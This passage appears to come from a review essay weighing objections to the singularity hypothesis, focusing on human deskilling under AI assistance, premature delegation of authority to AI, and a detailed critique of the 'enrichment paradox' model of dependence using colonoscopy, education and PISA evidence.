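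They call this a dilemma, since both outcomes are bad. They write about who makes decisions in industry and do not present their argument as a criticism of the singularity hypothesis. The argument is still relevant because they treat growing machine ability and falling human ability as parts of one process.

Terziyan and colleagues describe the graph as a conceptual summary of published studies, not the result of a regression or simulation, so the slopes are their judgement. The studies behind the human line include experiments in which people defer to wrong advice from AI, and one in which the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after doctors began to use AI. But the people in these studies were using AI as a tool under human control, and the graph shows human ability rising in that situation. It shows a clear fall only under autonomous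 AI, which none of these studies observed. Terziyan and colleagues reason that ability would decline faster under autonomous AI because people would no longer need even the skill of giving AI good instructions, which is plausible but an extrapolation.

They also write in one place that human cognitive skills are already declining, but in another that the evidence makes an inevitable decline plausible without proving it. The cautious statement fits their sources better. One study they cite found that pupils did worse without AI after practising with an ordinary chatbot, but not after practising with one that gave hints like a tutor. The effect on skills seems to depend on how people use AI as well as on how capable it is.

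### Lowered standards

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also turned the Turing test around in his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*, but his point differed from Scaruffi's. He argued that when a machine seems intelligent, the machine may have improved, or the person judging it may have lowered their standard for intelligence without necessarily losing any ability.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, describes a change in how AI researchers define their goal. Artificial general intelligence used to mean a machine equivalent to a human mind. OpenAI's charter instead defines it as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". This comparison excludes unpaid activities, such as playing with one's child. Vallor also objects to the word "superhuman". She argues that it implies having human powers to a greater degree,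 which is why people don't call a cheetah superhuman for outrunning them, and that present AI systems have no feelings or awareness.

In 2023 Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of losing control to superhuman AI. He asked in reply whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor is willing to leave that open, but she argues that even if the brain computes, people do much more than complete tasks efficiently. She is criticising a way of talking about AI and does not discuss the singularity hypothesis.

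Her argument still applies to Bostrom's definition, which requires a machine to greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest", because somebody has to decide which domains are of interest. Suppose people care about 100 activities and a machine is far better than they are at 60 of them. It doesn't meet the definition. If people then stop counting 35 of the other 40 as intelligence, the same machine is far better at 60 out of 65, or 92 percent, and might meet it.

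A defender can reply that people sometimes raise the standard for intelligence instead of lowering it. Chess once seemed a good test of intelligence, but few people treat it as one now that computers play it better than anyone. The label also doesn't affect what a machine can do, so a system that designs better chips will speed up AI progress whatever people call it. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine could meet his definition without being conscious. Lower standards can lead people to announce superintelligence sooner, but they can't directly cause an intelligence explosion. They may matter more through their effect on people's behavior, since someone who believes a machine is superintelligent has a reason to let it make decisions.

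Applying a standard also requires someone able to judge. Hutter considers what ordinary people would see if they watched an intelligence explosion from outside the computer in which the machines, or software copies of people, lived through it. At first the outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Later they could measure only crude statistical properties. Well-compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it, so a highly intelligent society might eventually look like noise to the outsiders too.

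Insiders might not notice an intelligence explosion either. If their minds and surroundings sped up together, they would only see the outside world seem to slow down. If the extra computing power went into more inhabitants instead of faster ones, no individual would become more intelligent, though the society as a whole might. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone being able to recognize it as one.

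He is thinking of extreme cases, but a milder form of the problem could come much sooner. When people can no longer follow a machine's reasoning, they can still check whether the bridges it designs stand and the medicines it develops work. They will find it much harder to judge advice whose effects take decades to appear, and will have to either reject it or take it on trust.

### Handing over authority

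The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the real danger was that people would trust machines far too early, not that machines more intelligent than people would take control. In Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, he warned that people would give "basically clueless" machines authority "far beyond their competence". According to Philosophy Break, he accepted that a singularity was possible in principle, but thought it far more difficult than its enthusiasts claimed.

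Others have raised the same objection to the singularity. J. Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, agrees with Stephen Hawking that AI poses an existential danger, but thinks it comes from the widespread use of autonomous machines rather than from machines that outsmart people. Hassani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, worries about the "premature assumption" of singularity, which could do harm even if the singularity never comes. Institutions that make this assumption treat AI as if it had already reached a comprehensive, self-sufficient intelligence, and so leave important decisions to systems that are still limited and brittle.

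Under the hypothesis, the human future ends up depending mainly on agents far more intelligent than people. Dennett and Hassani describe how it could instead depend on machines that are not more intelligent than people. Writers on "gradual disempowerment" have developed a related idea, in which people lose influence little by little as institutions need them less.

Current AI systems are much more competent than those Dennett had in mind, but their competence is uneven, which can make misplaced trust more likely. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for example, did the engineering well but wrote bad papers. A manager who saw only the working code and the finished manuscript might well have given them the next project too.

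Delegation also matters at the start of the process, because Bostrom's crossover requires a laboratory to let the system do most of the work of improving itself. Models of self-improvement usually represent this step as a rising share of tasks that AI can do, but how many it actually does also depends on how far its developers trust it and how serious a mistake would be for them.

Terziyan and colleagues expect people to hand more and more over to AI. They think instructing AI might have been the last skill people needed, but machines are already taking it over as they write their own instructions, choose their own tools and direct other AI systems. People would then approve or veto results after the machines had done most of the work. To explain why supervisors would give way, they borrow Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. Just as a planner can't gather all the knowledge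 scattered across an economy, they argue, a human supervisor can't keep up with everything a fast autonomous system knows.

The comparison explains why close supervision is inefficient, but it gives much less support to their further conclusion that autonomous AI, with suitable incentives and outside oversight, is a smaller risk than AI under flawed human control. The dispersed knowledge in Hayek's economy belongs to people, who use it for their own purposes. His argument doesn't imply that dispersing decisions among machines would serve people's purposes equally well.

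A defender of the singularity hypothesis might also reply that people can take back any authority they have given away, which they could not do with a true superintelligence. This is often correct. A company that dislikes its hiring software's decisions can switch it off, as long as somebody there still knows how to hire.

### Intelligence as the property of a civilisation

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that the hypothesis overlooks how most of what a person can do comes from language, education, tools and other people. No single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself, and in his view civilisation as a whole does the inventing. He wrote that civilisation has long improved its own means of invention, but has needed more and more researchers to keep progress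 roughly steady.

If he is right, Good's argument has a gap. Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, but large communities build AI systems. A machine that equals the best of 10,000 researchers adds only one more excellent researcher. It would cause an explosion only if it changed what the whole community can do.

Machines can do this if there are many of them. Ten thousand copies of that machine would at least double the research community, and Solomonoff's 1985 model already described a community of people and machines. Current systems also learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with much of what civilisation knows. Chollet's argument is therefore strong against the idea of one program rewriting itself in isolation, but much weaker against a large population of AI researchers with access to laboratories, factories and the internet. His remaining point,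 that progress stays steady while effort grows, is a claim about diminishing returns and depends on the evidence for them.

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), made a related objection in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, his 2012 commentary on Chalmers's paper. He argued that intelligence depends on constant interaction with the world through senses and action, so an intelligence explosion can't happen inside a closed system. He still expected intelligence beyond the human level, but thought it would emerge from the network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "global brain".

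Heylighen proposes a different kind of superintelligence, which does not fit Bostrom's definition well. If people are part of the superintelligent system, the system can exceed any one of them, but the comparison between machines and people is no longer clear. A larger collective is also not guaranteed to be more intelligent. Hutter observes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but that nobody knows whether intelligence keeps increasing without limit as the group grows, and that larger groups of people do not reliably make better decisions.

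Munkittrick proposed a closer merger of people and computers, which he called the "Cybernetic Singularity". Computers would take on more and more calculation, memory and data analysis, while people would supply imagination and strategy, until nobody could tell where one ended and the other began. Because everyone's ability would rise gradually, no single mind would far surpass the others. His example was "advanced chess", in which a person with a computer beat either one alone. It supports his case less well now, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little. He also wrote that computers could not reproduce any imaginative thinking, a claim that would be hard to defend today.

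Hutter gives a more general reason to doubt that a merger would keep people at the centre. A brain has a fixed capacity, even when connected directly to a computer. If the combined mind kept growing, only the artificial part would grow, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous. If a person and a computer contributed equally at first, and their contributions added together, the person would supply about a tenth of one percent of the total after the computer's contribution had doubled ten times. The merger would last longer if people contributed something the computer could not replace, just as research labour can't replace experiments.

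### What the classic accounts already include

It would be unfair to say that the classic authors forgot about people. Vinge's amplification route, for instance, allowed the human level to rise.

Chalmers's "defeaters" included disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Hutter's summary of the obstacles Chalmers discussed has two other groups. The first is structural obstacles, which lie in intelligence itself. There may be no room above the human level, the process may never start, returns may diminish, or designers may reach a design that no small change improves. The second is a lack of correlation between the ability that grows and the abilities people care about, which may have little to do with each other.

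If every laboratory gave up the research or governments banned it, there would be no singularity, but Chalmers's argument would still hold. Hutter thinks disinclination is the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one, and says Chalmers agrees. Hutter compares the problem to climate change, where politicians have found it hard to resist technology and market forces, and suspects that a singularity may already be unavoidable.

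The qualification about defeaters answers the charge that the hypothesis ignores human refusal, but not the rest of the objection. A defeater either stops the process or doesn't, so the qualification can't represent people who go on building AI while they lose skills, change their standards or delegate decisions they should have kept. The qualification also makes the conclusion less informative. "Superintelligence will arise unless something prevents it" can be true even if prevention is very likely, so anyone who wants a forecast has to study how people behave.

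### How far human decline changes the comparison

Defenders also reply that a decline in human ability should add very little to the gap between people and machines. People can lose only the abilities they have, and daily life presumably keeps those well above zero, while machine ability might grow by many orders of magnitude.

The arithmetic supports this if machines improve quickly. Let M be machine ability and H human ability, on a scale where it makes sense to divide one by the other. A fall in H of 21 percent, which is the relative size of the drop in the colonoscopy study, multiplies the ratio M/H by 1/0.79, or about 1.27. Suppose that machine ability doubles every four months. It then grows by the same factor in

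4 × log₂(1.27) ≈ 1.4 months.

The table repeats the calculation for other losses and for a slower rate of machine growth. All the figures are illustrations and not forecasts.

| Fall in human ability | M/H multiplied by | Equal to machine growth over (doubling every 4 months) | Equal to machine growth over (doubling every 2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.11 | 0.6 months | 3.6 months |
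| 21 percent | 1.27 | 1.4 months | 8 months |
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 months | 2 years |
| 90 percent | 10 | 13 months | 6.6 years |

At the faster rate, machines become a thousand times more capable in about 40 months. People would have to lose 99.9 percent of their ability to change the ratio as much without any machine progress. The 1.4 months is also an upper estimate for a loss like the one in the colonoscopy study, because the doctors got a fifth worse at finding growths, not at everything they do. So if an intelligence explosion is under way, the decline Scaruffi worries about would make almost no difference to when machines reach a given multiple of human ability.

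But the calculation depends on rapid growth in machine ability, which critics of the hypothesis dispute. If machine ability doubles only every two years, a 21 percent loss of human ability widens the gap as much as eight months of machine progress. If machine ability levels off, the gap can widen further only through human decline. People who doubt that an explosion will happen therefore have more reason to care about human decline than people who expect an explosion.

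### When a small decline matters

The reply based on size also fails where a task requires a minimum level of ability, because many consequences change abruptly as people get worse at something, while a ratio changes smoothly.

Suppose an AI system makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 tasks and a human reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, so two get through. If the reviewer's success rate falls by 21 percent, to about 63 percent, the number rises to about 3.7. An organisation that can tolerate only three would then exceed its limit, although the AI system has not changed. The same relative fall adds more errors when the reviewer is better. A reviewer who started by catching 95 percent would let through five times as many errors as before.

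People can also fail at checking without having lost any skill. In a study of 457 physicians that Terziyan and colleagues summarise, the physicians were right 73 percent of the time on their own, 76 percent with help from an ordinary AI model, and only 62 percent with a deliberately biased one. They knew enough to do better, but the biased model's advice misled them. In this case human review made the system look safer than it was.

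Using a second AI system as the reviewer might solve part of the problem, and AI reviewers did find many of the flaws in the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote. But the second system might miss the same flaws as the first. Hassani warns that AI systems tend to converge on similar designs and training, which he compares to planting a single crop. People who reason differently from AI systems are valuable reviewers partly because of that difference, even when they are less accurate overall.

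People also need a minimum level of ability to manage without a machine. Dennett warned that people who depend on cognitive tools risk becoming helpless if the tools shut down. He thought society could collapse within days if the internet crashed, though he did not regard the internet as an intelligent agent. In a simpler case, if landing a damaged aircraft by hand requires a score of 80 on a flying test, a pilot who scores 100 can no longer do it after losing 21 percent of that ability.

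A defender could answer that people will cross such thresholds anyway as machines improve. This is largely right for checking advanced work. If a person can review only machines up to, say, ten times as capable as they are, the limit depends on M/H, and a 21 percent decline in H brings it forward by the same 1.4 months as before. Keeping reviewers in good practice would then delay the limit very little.

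The answer doesn't work for the aircraft, or for checks that stay equally difficult, such as adding up a hospital's drug doses. The ability these require doesn't depend on how capable the best machine is, so rapid machine growth can't make a loss of human ability unimportant. The importance of the loss depends on how far above the minimum people start, how many of them stay in practice, and how long they would have to manage alone. A hospital might get through a day without its AI systems if a few of its doctors could still work unaided, but it would probably need most of them to get through a month.

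## Experiments on human skill under AI assistance, and a model of dependence

To show that AI lowers human ability, a study has to test people without AI after they have used it for a while, and compare them with non-users or with their own earlier results. Most research on AI at work and in school tests people while they still have the tool, so it measures what people and AI achieve together. Of the few studies that take the tool away, some found that people did worse, some found no change, and a few found improvement.

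### Students who practised with a chatbot

The pupils mentioned earlier were in a 2025 field experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. One group practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints like a tutor, and a control group used neither. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that after four 90-minute sessions the unrestricted group scored 17 percent lower than the control group on exams without AI, while the tutor group showed no loss. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* says, slightly more cautiously, that the tutor version "largely avoided" the harm. It adds that unrestricted access had improved pupils' results during practice.

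Because the experiment had a control group, it is good evidence that unrestricted access caused the lower scores. But the students were learning new material, so they probably didn't forget anything. They learned less than they would have by working through the problems themselves. The tutor version ran on the same kind of model, so the harm probably came from giving students ready-made answers.

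Other experiments in which AI gives help instead of answers also had good results. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent in mathematics, compared with 1.85 percent for those who received no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if its rules forbid it from giving answers.

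Broader reviews are also fairly positive, though they address a different question. Terziyan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 51 studies that found a large gain in students' performance with generative AI, but they warn that students can perform better without thinking better on their own. Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no reliable difference between studies using ChatGPT-3.5 and those using the more capable ChatGPT-4, or between short and long periods of use. This is only weak evidence against the idea that better AI harms learning more, because the studies may have been too few or too varied to reveal a difference.

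Terziyan and colleagues also rely on a large survey in which frequent AI users scored lower on tests of critical thinking. The survey can't show whether AI use lowered the scores, since people who find such thinking hard may turn to AI more often.

In a preprint published in June 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the electrical brain activity of people writing essays like those in the SAT, an American university entrance test. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the people using ChatGPT showed the lowest neural engagement. One would expect this whenever a tool does part of the work, whether or not the writer later loses skill. To detect a loss, researchers would have to compare how well the same people write unaided before and after a period of using ChatGPT.

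### Doctors who found fewer growths

The main evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI only on certain dates, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

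Budzyń and colleagues compared the unassisted examinations from the three months before AI arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to let the doctors get used to the system. The comparison covered 795 examinations before and 648 after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

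The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, or precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. This is a relative fall of 21 percent, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 37 percent. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, though this could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

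The study used the doctors' results from before AI was introduced as the control, so it was not a randomised comparison. The patients also differed between the two periods. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After adjusting for both differences, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31 percent lower odds of detecting an adenoma in the later period.

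Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, suspects that other differences between the patients remain. She also points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. Doctors inspect the bowel during withdrawal, and the time they take can strongly affect how much they find. Detection was low from the start compared with the American target of 35 percent, so doctors elsewhere might respond differently.

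Even if the fall was real, a change of habit seems a more likely cause than forgetting. After AI arrived, the doctors did 734 examinations with it and 648 without, so they still practised unaided almost half the time. It is hard to believe that doctors with decades of experience could lose a fifth of a skill in three months with that much practice. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the AI to mark something may search less thoroughly when it is off. Patients would suffer either way, but a habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

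A Norwegian trial gives some support to this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The order was the same for everyone, so this was not a randomised trial either. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

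| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The last figure did not differ reliably from the first in either group. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

This result is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23, a relative drop almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of general practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A count of larger polyps would also miss a decline that affected only the smallest ones.

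Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the effect may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That is possible, but the Norwegian doctors never worked without AI during the middle phase, so nobody knows whether they had lost any skill. To measure recovery, a study would first have to find a loss of skill and then keep testing the same people.

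Two other colonoscopy studies found no harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after AI was introduced, and the doctors who were already best at detection improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a "reassuring signal". In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. These findings are no stronger than the Polish one, because six doctors is a very small sample and people can improve for many reasons over three years.

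In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design with other possible explanations. That seems right. The colonoscopy studies justify checking doctors' unaided performance, but they don't establish that AI erodes it.

### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring good advice

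Other studies, like the earlier example of a biased model, show that AI errors can mislead physicians. Terziyan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which deliberately wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced the accuracy of radiologists reading mammograms, including very experienced ones. Park and colleagues cite another in which 42 percent of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. Training may not solve the problem, since Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians who had been taught how AI works still followed its mistakes.

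The opposite error also occurs. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians made open-ended diagnoses from written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians mostly didn't copy its answers, although they would have scored higher if they had.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose subtracting the better of the two separate scores from the joint score, then dividing by that better score. For the physicians and GPT-4 this gives (76 − 92)/92, or −0.17, so the pair did 17 percent worse than the AI alone. In Di Santi and Florida's own simulation, stopping the decline of human skill was not enough to make this figure positive, because people also had to contribute something that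 improved the joint result.

Overreliance is better established than skill loss, because researchers can induce it within an hour and compare people who receive good and bad advice. But overreliance mainly reflects poor judgement about when to trust a machine, so it is not evidence of lost skill.

### Whether tools destroy skill or reorganise it

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue instead that handing tasks to tools has usually led people to specialise in other skills rather than become less able. They build on earlier work on how thinking extends into tools, and point out that people have long used writing, written numbers, machines and computers for memory and calculation.

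Some of the evidence for this comes from memory experiments by Sparrow and colleagues, who found in 2011 that people who expected to be able to look something up remembered less of the content but more about where to find it. Terziyan and colleagues present this as a step towards decline, but it fits the reorganisation view at least as well, since remembering a location takes less effort and leads to the same information. Relying on the location is a good strategy as long as the source stays available and the person knows enough to understand it.

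Research on navigation and flying also suggests that gains and losses are specific to particular skills. Park and colleagues describe a study in which London taxi drivers had a larger posterior hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, than bus drivers on fixed routes. The difference grew with years of practice. Park and colleagues also report that airline pilots largely kept their manual flying skills but that 38 percent failed basic tests of situational awareness, a task that automation had taken over more completely. But the evidence on manual skills is less clear than they suggest, because a paper they cite for it is subtitled "flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills".

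People may also achieve more overall even if they do worse when the tool is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 8 percentage points. Suppose this detection rate rises by 8 points when AI is on and falls by 6 points when it is off. A hospital would then raise its overall detection rate by using AI in more than about 43 percent of colonoscopies. The real gain from AI may be smaller. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in some trials, doctors in the comparison group may already have been doing worse because they used AI on other days.

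Gutoreva and colleagues accept that reorganisation may turn out badly. Earlier tools mostly took over separate steps, while generative AI can search for evidence, weigh it, explain it and recommend a decision. People who hand over all of this may lose the ability to judge the result, which they would need in any new role as supervisors. Gutoreva and colleagues therefore blame "unstructured delegation" rather than the loss of particular skills.

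Most experiments can't distinguish decline from reorganisation because they measure only the skill that the AI took over. The Polish study, for example, counted adenomas but did not test whether the doctors had become better at anything else. To support the reorganisation view, researchers would have to show that people gained a new skill as well as losing the old one. The view's defenders have good historical examples, but little evidence yet of what people gain when they use generative AI.

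### A model in which dependence feeds on itself

Park and colleagues claim much more than the experiments do. They argue that once AI becomes capable enough, human ability suddenly collapses. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply makes a population of predators and prey unstable. Their model has three main quantities, each normally between 0 and 1:

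- **H** is human capability, where 1 means full competence.
- **D** is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI.
- **K** is the capability of the AI, on the same scale as H.

Two equations describe how the human quantities change:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first part of the first equation represents learning. People learn at rate α, only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and more slowly as they approach full competence (1 − H). They also learn faster if they already know something, which is why H appears in the first bracket. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no ability start again. The second part represents forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation.

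The simulation's standard values are 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β. With these values, someone with an H of 0.8 stays at that level by delegating about a quarter of their tasks. They improve if they delegate less and decline if they delegate more.

In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (K above H) and less when it is worse. The constant γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy one another, an effect equal to δ times the average level of delegation, D̄. If everyone behaves alike, D̄ equals D.

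When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. In one, people do everything themselves, practice keeps H near 1, and AI is worse than they are, so they have no reason to delegate. In the other, people delegate everything, H falls to zero through lack of practice, and AI is always better, so they have no reason to stop. Between these outcomes lies a balance point where H and D would stay constant but from which a small push can lead to either side. With the standard values, including 0.5 for both γ and δ, it moves as follows:

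| AI capability K | H at the balance point | D at the balance point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As AI improves, people need more ability and less delegation to stay independent. At K = 1 the balance point merges with the independent outcome, and from then on only full dependence is stable.

### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

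The equations therefore change behaviour at K = 1. The threshold of about 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 individuals with random variation, which Park and colleagues ran 50 times at each of 50 levels of K. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 for K below 0.80, then fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They define the threshold as the point where average capability falls most steeply. When they changed the other settings, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

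They attribute the difference from K = 1 to random variation, which can push individuals past the balance point. But the result also depends heavily on the starting point. Each simulated population starts with H near 0.8 and D near 0.1. Under the averaged equations, with the standard values and no randomness, a population that starts there becomes fully dependent once K reaches a value just under 0.75. Park and colleagues report that a population starting with H at 0.95 and D at 0.02 stays near full capability for every K below 1.

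The 0.85 threshold depends on how able people are when they encounter the AI and how much they already delegate, so it isn't a fixed property of AI or of human learning. The simulation also assumes that AI can do 70 percent of cognitive tasks, an assumption that appears in neither equation. Confusingly, the supplement puts the threshold at 0.85 in the averaged equations too, although the main text puts their change at K = 1.

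The claim that dependence is practically irreversible has a more serious problem. Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover. Their supplement says people would take about 2,000 time units to get from no capability to 0.5 after AI has gone. But that figure seems to assume that learning never speeds up, while in the equation people learn faster as their ability grows. Solving the equation gives about 92 units. Their sensitivity analysis gives 77.8, which matches a start from 0.01. Under complete delegation, falling from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 130 units, so in their model people recover faster than they decline.

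The remaining result is weaker but still worrying. If AI stays available and people keep choosing whatever is best at the task, nobody has a reason to practise and society stays dependent, though it could recover if it stopped delegating.

### What the data can and can't support

Park and colleagues fit the forgetting rate β to four cases, and each fit uses a single number:

| Case | Decline used | Period | Fitted β |
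|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

A model with one adjustable number will always pass exactly through one data point. If colonoscopy detection had fallen by 5 percent, β would have been 0.004 and the fit would have been just as good. The fits also leave out the learning part of the equation, so they can't test the feedback between learning and delegation that produces the collapse.

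Three of the four declines are doubtful. The mathematics students scored below a control group, not below their own earlier level. The navigation study found a correlation of −0.68 between satellite navigation use and spatial memory, which measures how closely the two vary together, not how much memory people lost. Park and colleagues also treat a 38 percent failure rate on a test of pilots as a 38 percent loss of capability, although a pilot can fail by scoring just below the pass mark.

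The colonoscopy fit can at least be tested against other studies. If detection kept falling at 2 percent a week, doctors would lose almost two-thirds of their ability in a year and about 95 percent in three. Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years. The full model could explain this, since the doctors kept practising, but then we can't predict much about the long run from the fitted rate alone.

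A larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average among the mostly rich member countries of the OECD fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption in place of delegation. The model explained 94.6 percent of the variation with three parameters. On a measure called BIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, it scored 521, better than an exponential model at 547 and a linear one at 541. (Lower is better.)

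That comparison may not be fair. Three shared parameters can't account for the large differences between countries such as Indonesia and Finland, so the enrichment model presumably starts each country from its own first score. The exponential model uses 15 of its parameters to set those starting levels. Counting 15 starting levels as parameters of the enrichment model too would raise its BIC to about 590, the worst of the three models.

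Internet adoption is also a poor stand-in for handing mathematics to a machine. Students use the internet for many other things, and a country can get more connected while its schools, population and curriculum change. The average fell 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic's school closures. Because the researchers supplied internet adoption as an outside input, the test doesn't involve the second equation, K or the threshold. The last scores are from before OpenAI released GPT-4.

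Park and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the evidence supports the rates of decay but not the threshold or the two stable states, and that readers should treat 0.85 as a hypothesis. They propose two tests that could distinguish their model from gradual decline. If the model is right, human ability should drop suddenly as AI improves, and it should not recover after AI is removed. The second prediction now looks doubtful even within the model.

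### What has happened since GPT-4

The model can also be checked against the years since 2023. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI system's benchmark score by that of human experts, capping the ratio at 1, and averaging over general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. A less favourable estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would lower its value to 0.83. Taken literally, these estimates mean that AI passed the threshold by 2024 at the latest, and the simulation then gives a fall in human capability of about 80 percent or more.

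None of the experiments described here found anything close to that. This counts against the strongest reading of the model, but the model is too vague to be refuted. The simulation runs for 200 steps of unspecified length, so the collapse should be almost complete by now if a step is a week, but mostly still to come if it is a month. Park and colleagues also warn that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real work, in which case the true K would be lower.

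The medical trial is a more direct problem for the delegation equation because it shows that people don't simply hand each task to whoever does it best. GPT-4 has a K of 1.00 on the medical licensing benchmark, so according to the equation, physicians should have handed their diagnoses to it. In the trial, GPT-4 did much better than the physicians, but having access to it hardly changed their scores. They might have delegated more after months of seeing it succeed.

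Chess is another counterexample. Computers have been better than every human player for many years, so K is above 1 and the equations allow only full dependence. Yet people still learn chess and play it very well, because they enjoy it and competition rules forbid computer help. A superintelligence would have a K above 1 in almost every field, but people could still keep skills they had reasons to practise, though many work skills have no such protection.

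Park and colleagues also model deliberate practice. With K at 0.9 and no policy, average human capability in their simulation is 0.159. Making people do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises it to 0.305, which they present as preserving 92 percent more capability. That is still far below the starting level of 0.8, and even 40 percent practice raises it only to 0.528. Random AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to practise. When AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, capability rises from 0.127 to 0.346.

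They also test the reorganisation view by giving people two skills and a fixed amount of time. If AI takes over the first skill and people spend the time they save on the second, their overall ability rises slightly. If AI then becomes good at both, both skills collapse. But the model leaves out skill in using or checking AI, which defenders of reorganisation expect people to gain. It therefore tests only the case in which people have no other skill to turn to.

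### From single skills to general decline

Researchers can't tell from a short study whether a drop in skill is a one-off or the start of a long decline. Di Santi and Florida suggest measuring the change with repeated "AI-off" tests, dividing the difference between two unaided scores by the time between them. In the Polish study, detection fell by 6 percentage points in about three months, or 2 points a month. Nobody expects that rate to continue, since detection would reach zero after another 11 months. The experienced Norwegian doctors lost only about 0.1 points a month over almost ten months, which could be chance. Researchers would learn far more from three or four tests of the same people over several years than from either figure.

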